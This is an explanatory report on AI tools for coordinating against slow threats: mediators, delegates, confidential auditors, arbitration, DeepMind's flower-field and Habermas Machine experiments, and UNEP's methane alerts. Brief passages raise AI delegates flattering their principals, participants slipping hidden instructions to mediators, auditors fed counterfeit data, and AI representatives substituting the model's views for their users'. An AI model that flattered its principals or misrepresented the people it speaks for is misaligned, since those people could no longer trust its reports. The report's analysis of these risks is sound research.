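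Good forecasters generally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the future is unlike the past. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5 per cent, and AI did solve one. Some slow threats could produce similar surprises, since a fishery that has shrunk by 1 per cent a year for thirty years can collapse the next year.

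Better forecasts would also help with some problems much more than others. Governments already know the size of the emissions gap and have not closed it, so forecasts would help less there than with drug resistance. But a model cannot forecast resistance well where laboratories have not measured it.

### Facilitation and negotiation

A group that sees the danger still has to agree on what to do about it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes how AI might speed this up for groups of 3 to 300 people. The system reads background material and interviews each person briefly and in private. It maps where they agree and disagree, does some research, and works out who is most likely to know something that would change the assessment. It then circulates a summary and a proposal. People approve the proposal or complain about it, and the system revises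 it until it has broad support.

AI can interview participants in parallel, so the three-hundredth adds almost no delay. The Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator, already does a version of this. Forethought doubts whether current models can accurately map any debate while it is still in progress, or withstand participants who lie or slip hidden instructions to the system.

After the COP31 talks in Antalya in November 2026, Turkish and EU accounts differed on what had blocked the final pact. With such a tool, confidential interviews with every delegation might have shown the hosts in time which terms each could accept. But if one party would never sign a text that mentioned fossil fuels and another would never sign without that mention, no wording could have satisfied both.

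AI delegates could go further by negotiating for each party. Each party tells its own delegate what it wants, and the delegate asks questions until it has a decent model of those wishes. The delegates then bargain through a neutral mediator, a separate system that receives each party's confidential information, keeps it from the others and searches for deals that every party would accept. A delegate consults its party when something important comes up, and eventually brings back a proposal and explains why it could not get more. 80,000 Hours suggests that such tools might simulate thousands of hours of negotiation before proposing anything.

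AI could help most when a negotiation covers many issues. Ten issues with three options each allow 59,049 possible packages, and human negotiators will explore only a handful. Suppose an oil exporter would lose 2 points from a clause on fossil fuels and gain 3 from relief on a border tariff, while an importer would gain 4 from the clause and lose 1 from the relief. The exporter would reject the clause alone, and the importer would reject the relief alone. Together the measures leave the exporter 1 point better off and the importer 3 points better off, but neither country wants to be the first to admit what it would trade away. An AI mediator that both trust could find the package without either having to make that admission first.

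Forethought concedes that nobody can yet secure such a system well enough for high stakes. Developers also don't know how to make a delegate serve its principals' real interests instead of telling them what they want to hear. The suggested pilots are modest, such as agreeing on the temperature of an office. A treaty would give the parties far stronger reasons to deceive the mediator than these pilots would.

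### The cost of private information

That last difficulty would remain even with perfect software. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when two parties hold private information, no procedure guarantees that they will reach every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises them or they give up the right to walk away.

Suppose a rich government offers to pay a poorer one to close a coal power station. The closure is worth *v* to the buyer and costs the seller *c*. Each government knows only its own figure, and each figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 billion, regardless of the other.

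Closing the plant makes sense whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which happens half the time. In those cases, *v* exceeds *c* by an average of a third of a billion dollars. A procedure that found every worthwhile deal would therefore produce an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of a billion dollars, or about $167 million.

Suppose a mediator now asks both governments for their figures and sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer's true value is $800 million and it expects the seller to be honest, reporting that value gives it an average gain of $160 million. If it claims a value of only $533 million, it misses some deals but pays less for the rest, and its average gain rises to $213 million. The seller has the same reason to exaggerate its cost.

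When both governments bluff as well as they can, the buyer offers two thirds of its true value plus $83 million, and the seller asks for two thirds of its true cost plus $250 million. With a true value of $800 million and a true cost of $600 million, the buyer offers $617 million and the seller asks for $650 million, so a deal worth $200 million falls through. They agree only if the buyer's true value exceeds the seller's true cost by at least $250 million. The average gain drops to about $141 million, or about 84 per cent of the maximum. The deals that fail are about 44 per cent of the worthwhile ones, and they are the least valuable.

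Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that even a cleverer mediator could not do better in this example. Whatever the procedure, with any number of rounds of offers and AI delegates, each government will settle on its best strategy. A mediator could instead ask both governments for their true figures and play those strategies on their behalf. Neither would gain by lying, because if a lie helped, the strategy played for it would not have been its best. Every procedure therefore has an honest equivalent with the same results, so we only need to show that no honest procedure beats 9/64.

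The mediator could make lying pointless by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, since neither government's report would then affect its own price. Every worthwhile deal would go through. But with the figures above, the buyer would pay $600 million and the seller would receive $800 million, leaving the mediator $200 million short. The shortfall averages $167 million, which equals the average gain from the deals. No other procedure can complete every worthwhile deal with a smaller average shortfall, so a mediator without outside money has to let some of those deals fail.

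This argument holds however fast or intelligent the mediator is, as long as it has to rely on the parties' word. If the mediator could inspect both governments' records and see that the true figures were $800 million and $600 million, it could propose $700 million and secure the full gain for them every time.

Checking the seller alone would be enough to find every worthwhile deal, because the mediator could set the price at the seller's true cost and let the buyer decide. But the seller would then gain nothing, so it would have little reason to volunteer. If both submit to an audit and split the gains equally, each gains $83 million on average, compared with $70 million when both bluff. A seller whose true cost is below about $150 million would still prefer to bluff, although refusing the audit would suggest that its cost was low. The harder problem is verifying how much a government values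 a cooler climate. An auditor can add up a power station's debts and contracts, but has no such records for that value.

A mediator can also get past the limit by controlling what the parties learn about their own figures, as in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023). In one version, the buyer learns only whether its value is above a third of a billion, and the seller learns only whether its cost is below two thirds of a billion. They trade at half a billion if both answers are yes. They sometimes make a bad deal, but they have less private information to bluff about.

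| What the governments and the mediator know | Cases that end in a deal | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mediator can check both figures | 50% | $167 million | 100% |
| Each government knows only its own figure | 28% | $141 million | 84% |
| Each government knows only whether its figure is high or low | 44% | $148 million | 89% |

With finer categories, Schottmüller reaches 97.5 per cent. The idea is more plausible because governments really are unsure how much climate change will cost them. But an AI would have to deliberately keep elected governments unsure of their own interests, which would be very hard to defend.

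The 84 per cent figure applies only to this example, and real negotiations differ from it in important ways. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that the loss nearly disappears when the same parties settle many similar, unrelated deals at once, because a mediator can limit how often each party claims to be a hard case. AI should be good at handling such bundles. But slow threats involve many parties who must pay for something they all share, and George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that as such a group grows, the chance that a voluntary scheme goes ahead can fall towards zero.

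Private information is also only one obstacle. In the ten-country game, every country knows all the payoffs, and each still does 0.7 better by not paying, however skilled the mediation.

### Auditors that keep secrets and judges that cost little

Verification can help with both obstacles, because it makes it harder to bluff before a deal and cheat afterwards. Parties often resist it because an inspector would see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Forethought proposes an AI auditor that reports its conclusions but not the data it inspects.

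Suppose a poultry company promises a regulator that it will stop using antibiotics to fatten birds. Its purchase records would show whether it had stopped, but they would also reveal its suppliers and feed recipes. The company and the regulator jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reviews all of the company's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then tells both sides whether the company kept its promise, how complete the data looked and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the data from the auditor's servers.

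This is one of the least mature proposals. The company could feed the auditor a false set of books, and one project Forethought recommends is building a system that tries to detect whether it is in a counterfeit environment. The company also needs assurance that the software leaks nothing, ideally from hardware that can prove which program it is running. An auditor that checks only records will miss unrecorded transactions, such as a farm manager's cash purchases of antibiotics. Audits of legal documents, company finances and supply chains look like more realistic places to start.

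The treaty evidence is another reason for caution, because enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Confidential verification would therefore probably matter most where a penalty depends on what it finds.

Cheap AI arbitration could provide the penalty for breaking an agreement. Some agreements are not worth signing now because resolving a dispute would cost more than the agreement is worth. In Forethought's design, the parties add a standard clause to their contract and confirm that the AI has understood the terms. If they have a dispute, the AI collects the documents, interviews both sides, considers the case from different legal and moral viewpoints, and issues a ruling with reasons. It can also release money from escrow, where a third party holds it until someone meets or breaks a condition. A party can pay a small fee to have the AI review the case again,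 or a larger one to bring in a human or eventually go to court.

AI systems still struggle to weigh conflicting evidence about what happened in the physical world, and nobody can yet prove that a given system is neutral. Courts would also have to recognise their rulings, unless the escrow made that unnecessary.

Escrow could remove the incentive to cheat in the ten-country game. If each country deposited 0.8 and forfeited it by not paying, a country that cheated would gain 0.7 but lose 0.8. Canada escaped Kyoto's penalty by leaving the treaty, but it could not have recovered such a deposit by leaving. Countries would still be tempted to stay out from the start, and no software can make a sovereign state hand over its money. They could agree to start the scheme only when all ten have paid in, which would remove that temptation but let any one country block the scheme. An AI arbitrator would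 make the scheme cheaper to run and perhaps easier to trust. It would also make decisions, whereas an AI forecaster only gives advice and an AI mediator only helps parties reach agreement.

### Bargaining without the people who will suffer

Many of the people a slow threat will harm are not yet born, which weakens the case for AI negotiation more than the case for the other tools. An AI delegate ordinarily learns what the people it represents want by asking them, and they can correct its mistakes. Forethought notes that a delegate could represent a group or coalition, so someone could build one for the people of 2100, but it couldn't ask them anything and they couldn't correct it. Whoever built it would in effect choose its instructions.

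The delegate would also have nothing to bargain with. In the coal example, the rich government could pay, and the poorer one could refuse to close the plant. People who do not yet exist can do neither, and present governments can carry on without their consent. Their delegate could only act as an adviser, appealing to the conscience of people alive today.

Future people can pay for prevention only through debt. Suppose that in the ten-country game, 1 unit of prevention produces its 3 units of benefit after forty years. If governments borrow that 1 unit at 2 per cent interest above inflation, their successors will owe 2.21 units and gain 0.79 overall. At 3 per cent, they would owe 3.26 and lose 0.26. An AI broker could look for such bargains, but present voters would have to approve them, and a government could borrow on behalf of future people and spend the money on itself. A confidential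 auditor could at least check where the money went.

Facilitation has a similar gap, since it can only collect the views of people it can interview. But it could include more young people, and a child who is ten in 2026 will be 84 in 2100.

Forecasting might make the interests of future people more vivid, for instance by giving a minister an estimate of how many patients a resistant infection will kill in a particular city in 2060. But in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of scenario planning argued that the main benefit often comes from getting officials into a room to think about the future, and that automating the exercise could make future generations feel more distant to them. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is plausible that officials who only read the results would think less about the people affected.

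Verification and arbitration suit slow threats better because the people harmed do not have to take part. Software could keep checking a government's promise for decades, through changes of minister and party, at little cost. Such a system would need rules for replacing its model every few years without changing the standard it applies. It would also hold later generations to terms they never negotiated, and Forethought itself warns that commitment tools could lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them.

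Members of long-lived agreements also have plenty of time to find loopholes. Forethought proposes "charter tech", which would read a draft treaty or constitution, model the incentives it creates, predict how people will exploit it and suggest safer wording. It might have flagged the loophole in Kyoto's penalties. But Scott Barrett criticised Kyoto's enforcement in *Environment and Statecraft* eight years before Canada announced its withdrawal, so governments already had the analysis and lacked the will to use it.

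These tools may reach businesses and wealthy users first. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, although one company has also worked for the British government. Aguirre doubts that market incentives will produce neutral mediators for large groups. Forethought expects diplomacy to adopt coordination tools more slowly than business, and worries that expensive ones will favour wealthy users by default. The tools could also help cartels or coup plotters coordinate. Even without such abuse, a climate ministry might have to negotiate unaided against an oil company that has a very good AI delegate.

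## What do experiments with AI mediators and AI allocators show?

Researchers have tested two forms of AI-assisted coordination with people. In one, an AI decides how to divide a shared resource. In the other, an AI brokers agreement by drafting a statement that people who disagree might all accept. Google DeepMind ran the main experiments of both kinds, with small groups and low stakes.

### Four players and a field of flowers

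In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested an AI steward with a game in which four strangers share a field of flowers. The field starts at its maximum of 200 flowers. In each round a manager offers flowers to the players, and each player decides how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Every returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers in the field. If the field falls to zero, it never recovers. The game lasts 40 rounds, but the players do not know that.

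Suppose the manager always divides the whole field equally, so each player first receives 50 flowers. If all four keep everything, they earn 50 each and the field is gone. If they each keep 14 and return 36, the field grows back to 200, and repeating this every round earns them 560 each by the end. But when one player returns a flower, the manager splits the resulting 1.4 flowers four ways, and the player gets back only 0.35. Countries in the ten-country game faced much the same temptation, since each received 0.3 for every unit it spent.

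The manager can change these incentives by dividing the flowers differently. A proportional rule divides them according to how many each player returned in the previous round. As long as the field is below its limit, a player then gets back the full 1.4 flowers for each one returned, as if each of the four players had a private field. A mixed rule divides half the field equally and half proportionally, so a player gets back about 0.88 flowers for each one returned.

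The proportional rule has a serious flaw. A player who returns nothing in one round, whether from greed or carelessness, receives nothing in the next and, with nothing to return, is shut out for the rest of the game.

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups. Forty groups played under each of the three fixed rules, and the other forty played under an AI manager.

| Manager's rule | Flowers a player gets back for each one returned | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Inequality of earnings (Gini) |
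|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 0.88 | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 1.4 | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| AI | Varies | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises as earnings become more unequal. It was low under the equal and mixed rules, but most of those fields collapsed and nobody earned much. Koster and colleagues report that the groups with the AI manager earned the most, about 150 per cent more in total than the proportional groups, which came second.

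The survival figures are less impressive. Out of forty groups under each rule, the AI kept the field alive in 26, compared with 24 for the proportional rule. It kept all four players in the game in about 14 groups, compared with 12 for the mixed rule. Statistical tests found no advantage over the proportional rule in how long the field lasted, or over the mixed rule in how many players stayed active. But the AI matched each rule at what that rule did best, while neither rule matched the other at its strength.

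### What the AI learned

An AI that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide. Koster and colleagues therefore started with 537 games between people, some under simple rules and some under early AI managers. They trained neural networks to imitate the players by predicting how much a person would return, given the offers, the previous returns and the size of the field. They then trained the AI manager on these virtual players to raise the players' total earnings. When real people played, the results closely matched those predicted by the simulation.

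The trained manager was generous when the field was full and strict when it was low. It often cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then offered them more to draw them back. These short exclusions resemble the mild first penalties that Ostrom found in communities that looked after their resources well. They also avoid the proportional rule's permanent exclusions, each of which removed a potential contributor.

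Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It divides a fraction *w* of the field equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, with

*w* = (flowers in the field / 200)²²

The large exponent keeps the rule almost purely proportional until the field is nearly full. At 150 flowers, a player who returned nothing last time gets almost nothing. At 180, *w* is about 0.1 and that player gets 4 flowers. At 200, *w* is 1 and everyone gets 50. The most generous players therefore help the field recover, and the others rejoin when there is enough to give them a substantial share. In simulations, readmitting them earlier worked badly because their shares were too small for them to take part properly.

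In a second experiment, the simple rule and the AI both earned players more than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the two. Koster and colleagues then trained a better AI on the larger set of games they now had, and compared it with the simple rule in 160 new groups. The new AI produced higher total earnings, but the simple rule shared them more equally. Somebody has to decide which matters more, and in this experiment the researchers did so when they told the AI to maximise total earnings.

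The players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. But the comparison was uneven, because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but said only that the AI aimed to earn everyone as much as possible. Players may have liked the explanation as much as the rule. That would still be a good reason to use a rule people can understand, especially if they earn almost as much under it.

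A final experiment tested whether cooperation would last as players gained experience. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half under the new AI and half under the proportional rule. The proportional groups were told in their instructions that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer. Their earnings still fell between the first game and the third, while earnings under the AI rose. These players knew exactly how much restraint was needed but did not show enough of it, which is evidence against the idea that better forecasts alone will solve such problems.

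### Many overlapping fields

Real communities rarely depend on a single shared resource. A fishing village may share one bay with its northern neighbours and another with its southern ones, and a port may have a stake in a dozen. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated this overlap. Each player shares a pool with its neighbours in a network and takes part in theirs. Cooperating means contributing to all of these pools, so a player with 20 neighbours must support 21 of them. Players who run out of resources cannot cooperate.

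The fixed rules failed much as they had with people. Equal division drove cooperation to nearly zero, while proportional division kept about half the players cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. An AI planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent with a Gini of about 0.3. Those figures come from networks in which a few players have very many connections.

Oin and colleagues also extracted simpler rules from the planner. The best division depends on how full the pool is in evenly connected networks, as it did with the flowers, but on a player's position in uneven ones. Players at the edge need protection from running out, those in the middle need a reward for contributing, and the well-connected ones need to give back some of their gains. For fisheries, this would mean a quota formula that works in one bay could fail along a whole coast unless it accounted for who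 fishes where.

No people took part in the study. Its simulated players changed strategy by a fixed formula, so it shows only what the planner could do with players of that kind. Koster and colleagues' results are considerably more convincing because they had human data to check their virtual players against.

### How the Habermas Machine works

An allocator can impose its decision, but most responses to slow threats require people to agree first. DeepMind's other system, the Habermas Machine, is meant to help them do so. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people would reach agreement if they reasoned together under ideal conditions.

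Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, mostly in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A discussion goes through these steps:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
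3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and picks a winner. It repeats this to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and then privately criticise the winner.
6. The system writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants vote again.

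The election compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose five people are discussing a fuel tax. Draft A would raise the tax, draft B would raise it and refund the money to households, and draft C would leave it unchanged. Two people rank the drafts A, B, C. Two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so B wins even though only one person ranks it first.

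This voting method does not protect minorities by itself. If three of the five had put A first, A would have won whatever the other two thought. The criticisms seem to provide the protection. Minorities made up 29 per cent of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first round of statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Participants still preferred the revised statement to the original about two times in three, so the changes did not simply trade one side's approval for the other's.

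To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine got a round of criticism in this test. The result shows that the machine can write a better summary than a motivated amateur, but it is little evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat who knows which ministers dislike each other.

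AI-mediated discussions also brought opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. It rose by about 8 points, equivalent to about four people in every hundred changing sides. Agreement did not change when participants only read one another's opinions, so the mediation must have contributed something. But opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. In that case, the AI's main advantage would be that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

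The team then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the usual expert testimony. Support for reaching net-zero emissions rose from 75 to 80 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The machine seems to help most when people have not already taken a side, which is encouraging for a little-discussed problem like antibiotic use but less so for fossil fuels.

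### From five people to a thousand

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, is more cautious about using the machine in politics. One concern is that if the model that predicts people's rankings is less accurate for some participants, for instance because they write in non-standard English, it in effect miscounts their votes. The paper proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

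Scale is a larger concern. Language models can now process thousands of opinions at once, but a person cannot easily check whether the resulting summary is accurate. A statement written to win approval from a thousand people may also end up short and bland. Tessler and colleagues suggest building agreement in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the model would draft a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level.

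That makes errors easier to find, but it could also hide a minority's objections. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents oppose a plan and are spread evenly, three to a table. If each table's statement leaves out their objection, all 100 statements will support the plan, and the later rounds won't show that nearly a third of the town opposes it. The criticism rounds at each table would have to prevent this, and nobody has tested whether they do.

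Several critics see a more basic problem than accuracy. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, and whom it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's point as a disagreement with the reading of Habermas behind the machine, since Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, people are supposed to give each other reasons, but participants in the Habermas Machine never address each other.

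In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticise the machine as part of a tendency to treat democratic conflict as a technical problem. They compare the machine with the European Union's citizens' panels, which in their view neutralised political conflict and achieved little democratic outreach. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's design gives humans a secondary role.

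The political objection seems strongest for problems with identifiable losers. A coal miner who opposes a climate plan may understand everyone's views and still not want to lose a job. A better-worded statement wouldn't help the miner, but a strike or a vote might win some compensation. The objection is weaker where people mostly want the same thing and have not had the chance to work out the details. Consultation without AI can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe public consultations in the United States that produced a fairer formula for allocating donated kidneys but took 20 years.

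Zaghouani proposes a partial remedy in which the system would show which contributions each clause of a group statement came from. To check a link, it would remove a contribution and regenerate the clause to see if it changed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and only people could ratify the result. This would help someone who suspects that the system left out their views, but it would not address the lack of direct conversation.

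### AI representatives

Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. A more radical option is to let an AI take part on each person's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. It can also propose statements. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them.

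Low and colleagues analysed the site when it had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes about the user were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own software were just as similar to one another.

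The most likely explanation is that the agents' opinions on the topic came partly from the language model itself. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and Low and colleagues did not ask users how accurate the opinions were. But if this explanation is right, a thousand AI representatives might seem to show broad public support for a policy when their opinions come mostly from one model. Because the result would look like a vote, this shared error would be hard to notice.

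Users rarely corrected these errors. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own software, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the opinions, but many probably never looked at them. Correcting an agent's notes changes only its future opinions, so its user has to find and fix mistakes in earlier ones by hand, which takes more work the more discussions the agent has joined.

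Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the agents and how specific it was. The specificity scale ran from 1 (a pure principle) through 2 (a direction without specifics) to 5 (a drafted policy). The site's own method was rated the most representative, but it scored only 2.2 for specificity with one judge and 1.5 with the other. Asking a single model to be specific raised these scores to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the result much less representative, while the other rated it only slightly less so.

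The judges' disagreement makes the size of the trade-off uncertain, but the trade-off is familiar from treaty negotiations. Nearly every government can endorse using antibiotics responsibly, but fewer will endorse a ban on a particular drug in animal feed from a particular date. High approval for an AI's statement may only mean that agreeing to it doesn't commit anyone to do anything.

### Simulated treaties and shared lakes

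Other researchers have used AI to simulate the negotiation itself. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project, AI for Global Climate Cooperation, in which software agents learn to pursue their own welfare while researchers search for negotiation rules that lead the agents to cooperate. The project's simulator, RICE-N (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022), divides the world into imaginary regions that choose how much to invest, trade and cut emissions, then calculates the effects on their economies and the climate.

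In one of RICE-N's example protocols, regions negotiate in pairs, each proposing how much it will cut emissions and what it wants in return. Once a region has accepted, the software prevents it from cutting less than it promised. This is convenient for studying agreement, but it leaves out the problem of compliance, which Kyoto never solved. Other teams can weaken the enforcement or add trade penalties and see what changes, and I expect this to be the most valuable use of RICE-N.

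Koster and colleagues could check their virtual players against hundreds of real games. No comparable record exists for climate treaties, so nobody knows how closely RICE-N's regions resemble elected governments. Galaz and colleagues add that such models are expensive to run and that their learned behaviour is hard to interpret.

Language models have also played resource games against each other. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave five AI agents a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents chose how much to catch and could discuss it, then the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent could have caught 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk, and when prompted to consider what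 would happen if everyone caught as much as they themselves planned to.

Those models are more than two years old and much weaker than current ones, so the failure rate is probably out of date. A harder question is how cooperative an AI delegate should be. A fishing company would not want a delegate that gave up part of the company's catch for the good of the lake, and might well replace it with one that bargained harder. If every company did so, the delegates would recreate the original collective action problem.

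### From the laboratory to real resources

The flower experiments compared an AI with fixed formulas, not with unaided human institutions. The players could not talk, vote or write their own rules. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that people cooperate more in experiments that allow such things, and Ostrom's villages used them to look after their pastures. A fairer test would give some groups an AI manager and let others talk and make their own rules. The AI might still do better, but beating the equal rule is no evidence that it would.

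The AI manager also had undisputed authority. It controlled every flower, and nobody could leave, appeal its decisions or lobby it to change its policy. A government that already sets fishing quotas has something like this power, and Koster and colleagues compare the manager's offers to quotas. Nobody has such power over the atmosphere, so an AI cannot discipline a country by withholding its share.

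The stakes were tiny, since the exchange rate shown to players made 50 flowers worth 40 pence, and losing a few rounds' income was easy to forgive. If a round were a fishing season, an exclusion of one to five rounds could bankrupt a boat owner with a loan to repay, and the generous offer afterwards would come too late. The flowers also grew back by the next round for the same four people, whereas people who show restraint in the face of a slow threat may never see the benefit.

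The Habermas Machine's participants had even less at stake, since no decision depended on what they wrote. Negotiators in a real dispute would have reasons to mislead the system. The revised statements gave critics more weight than their share of the group, so a delegate who noticed this could criticize a draft they found acceptable to move the next one closer to their own position.

The simple rule is the easiest of these results to use. A fisheries authority would need to adapt the formula's numbers to its own stocks and fishers, since fish grow differently from the flowers in the game and fishers behave differently from online volunteers. It could then publish the formula, let fishers argue about it and try it in a few bays. The AI would have acted only as an adviser, and the authority could keep, change or drop the rule without it.

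Any such rule also depends on accurate records. The computer in the flower game recorded every return, so nobody could lie. Suppose instead that players report their own returns, and that three honestly return five sevenths of what they receive while the fourth returns nothing but reports the same amount as the others. The proportional rule, the simple rule and the AI manager would all treat the four players alike, because their records would look the same. If the manager keeps handing out the whole field, the field shrinks by a quarter each round, and only 11 of the 200 flowers are left after ten rounds. By then the cheat has earned 189 flowers and each honest player has earned 54. The AI manager could hold some flowers back to slow the decline, but that would also punish the three honest players.

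## Does better monitoring make governments and companies act?

Outside the laboratory, somebody has to record what each party does. AI already helps with this for one slow threat. The United Nations uses it to find large methane leaks from space, then tells the governments and companies responsible.

If information alone can ever make governments and companies act, it should do so on methane emissions from oil and gas. Methane is the main component of natural gas. Over 20 years it warms the climate about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about a decade in the air, so cuts take effect quickly. According to the United Nations, existing technology could prevent around 75 per cent of these emissions, often cheaply or even at a profit.

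### From a satellite image to an alert

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023. It uses images from more than 30 satellite instruments. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so a plume appears as a patch where less sunlight at those wavelengths reaches the satellite. Some natural surfaces and buildings can look similar, so AI models pick out the patches most likely to be methane. An analyst checks each one before UNEP notifies the government or the operator, generally within 15 days of the satellite's observation. UNEP then monitors the site to see whether the plume has gone.

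Analysts can handle 12 to 15 times more data with the AI, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), and the system has processed more than 1.3 million satellite observations since 2023. The AI had already flagged 80 to 85 per cent of the detections that analysts confirmed, and analysts found the rest without it. These figures don't measure what share of the world's leaks the analysts and the AI find, because nobody can count the plumes that both missed. Satellites also miss many smaller sources, and Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* notes that together these make up a significant share of emissions.

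### Responses and repairs

UNEP counts a response when somebody investigates an alert and sends back information about the plume. A ministry that reports that a valve is broken and it has no money to replace it has therefore responded, even though the gas is still escaping. News reports sometimes confuse responding to an alert with fixing the leak. Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) describes the UN's target for 2030 as helping countries "investigate and fix" 80 per cent of major leaks, but the target in UNEP's own announcement (2026) is an 80 per cent response rate.

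| | Alerts since launch | Alerts that got a response | Sources with a confirmed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 1,200 | 1% | No total given |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25, in 10 countries |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40, in 10 countries |
| November 2026 | No new figure | No new figure | 46, in 13 countries |

The 2024 figures come from UNEP's *An Eye on Methane* (2024) and the 2025 figures from S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025). The November figures come from a UNEP statement carried by Business News This Week (2026), which also says that 13 countries now answer at least 80 per cent of their alerts and nine of those answer every alert. These are not the same 13 countries as in the table. Turkmenistan, for example, has repaired leaks but answers only about a fifth of its alerts. Ten countries had reached 80 per cent by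 June, and UNEP names four that have reached it since, which suggests that one of the original ten has fallen below it.

Few of the leaks that UNEP reports end in a repair. By early 2026 it had reported more than 5,600 plumes from over 1,500 sources, according to *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six fixes amount to about 3 per cent of those sources. They amount to less than 1 per cent of the plumes, but that figure understates the repair rate because UNEP often sends several alerts about the same source.

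Many alerts also concern events that nobody could repair. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who work on the system, report that most of the plumes they received feedback on came from short releases that local rules allow, such as those during planned maintenance or an emergency. Other operators have made only temporary fixes or need months or years to make permanent ones. This probably explains part of the gap, but the feedback covers only about 170 sources and comes from governments and companies, which would rather describe a leak as permitted than admit they neglected it. Permitted releases warm the climate just as much, and governments could tighten the permits.

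It is also unclear how many of the 46 repairs happened because of an alert. Satellites can confirm that a leak has stopped, but the operator might have fixed it anyway. The Algerian case is persuasive because a faulty flare had leaked gas for almost 40 years before an alert led to its repair, but other cases are harder to judge.

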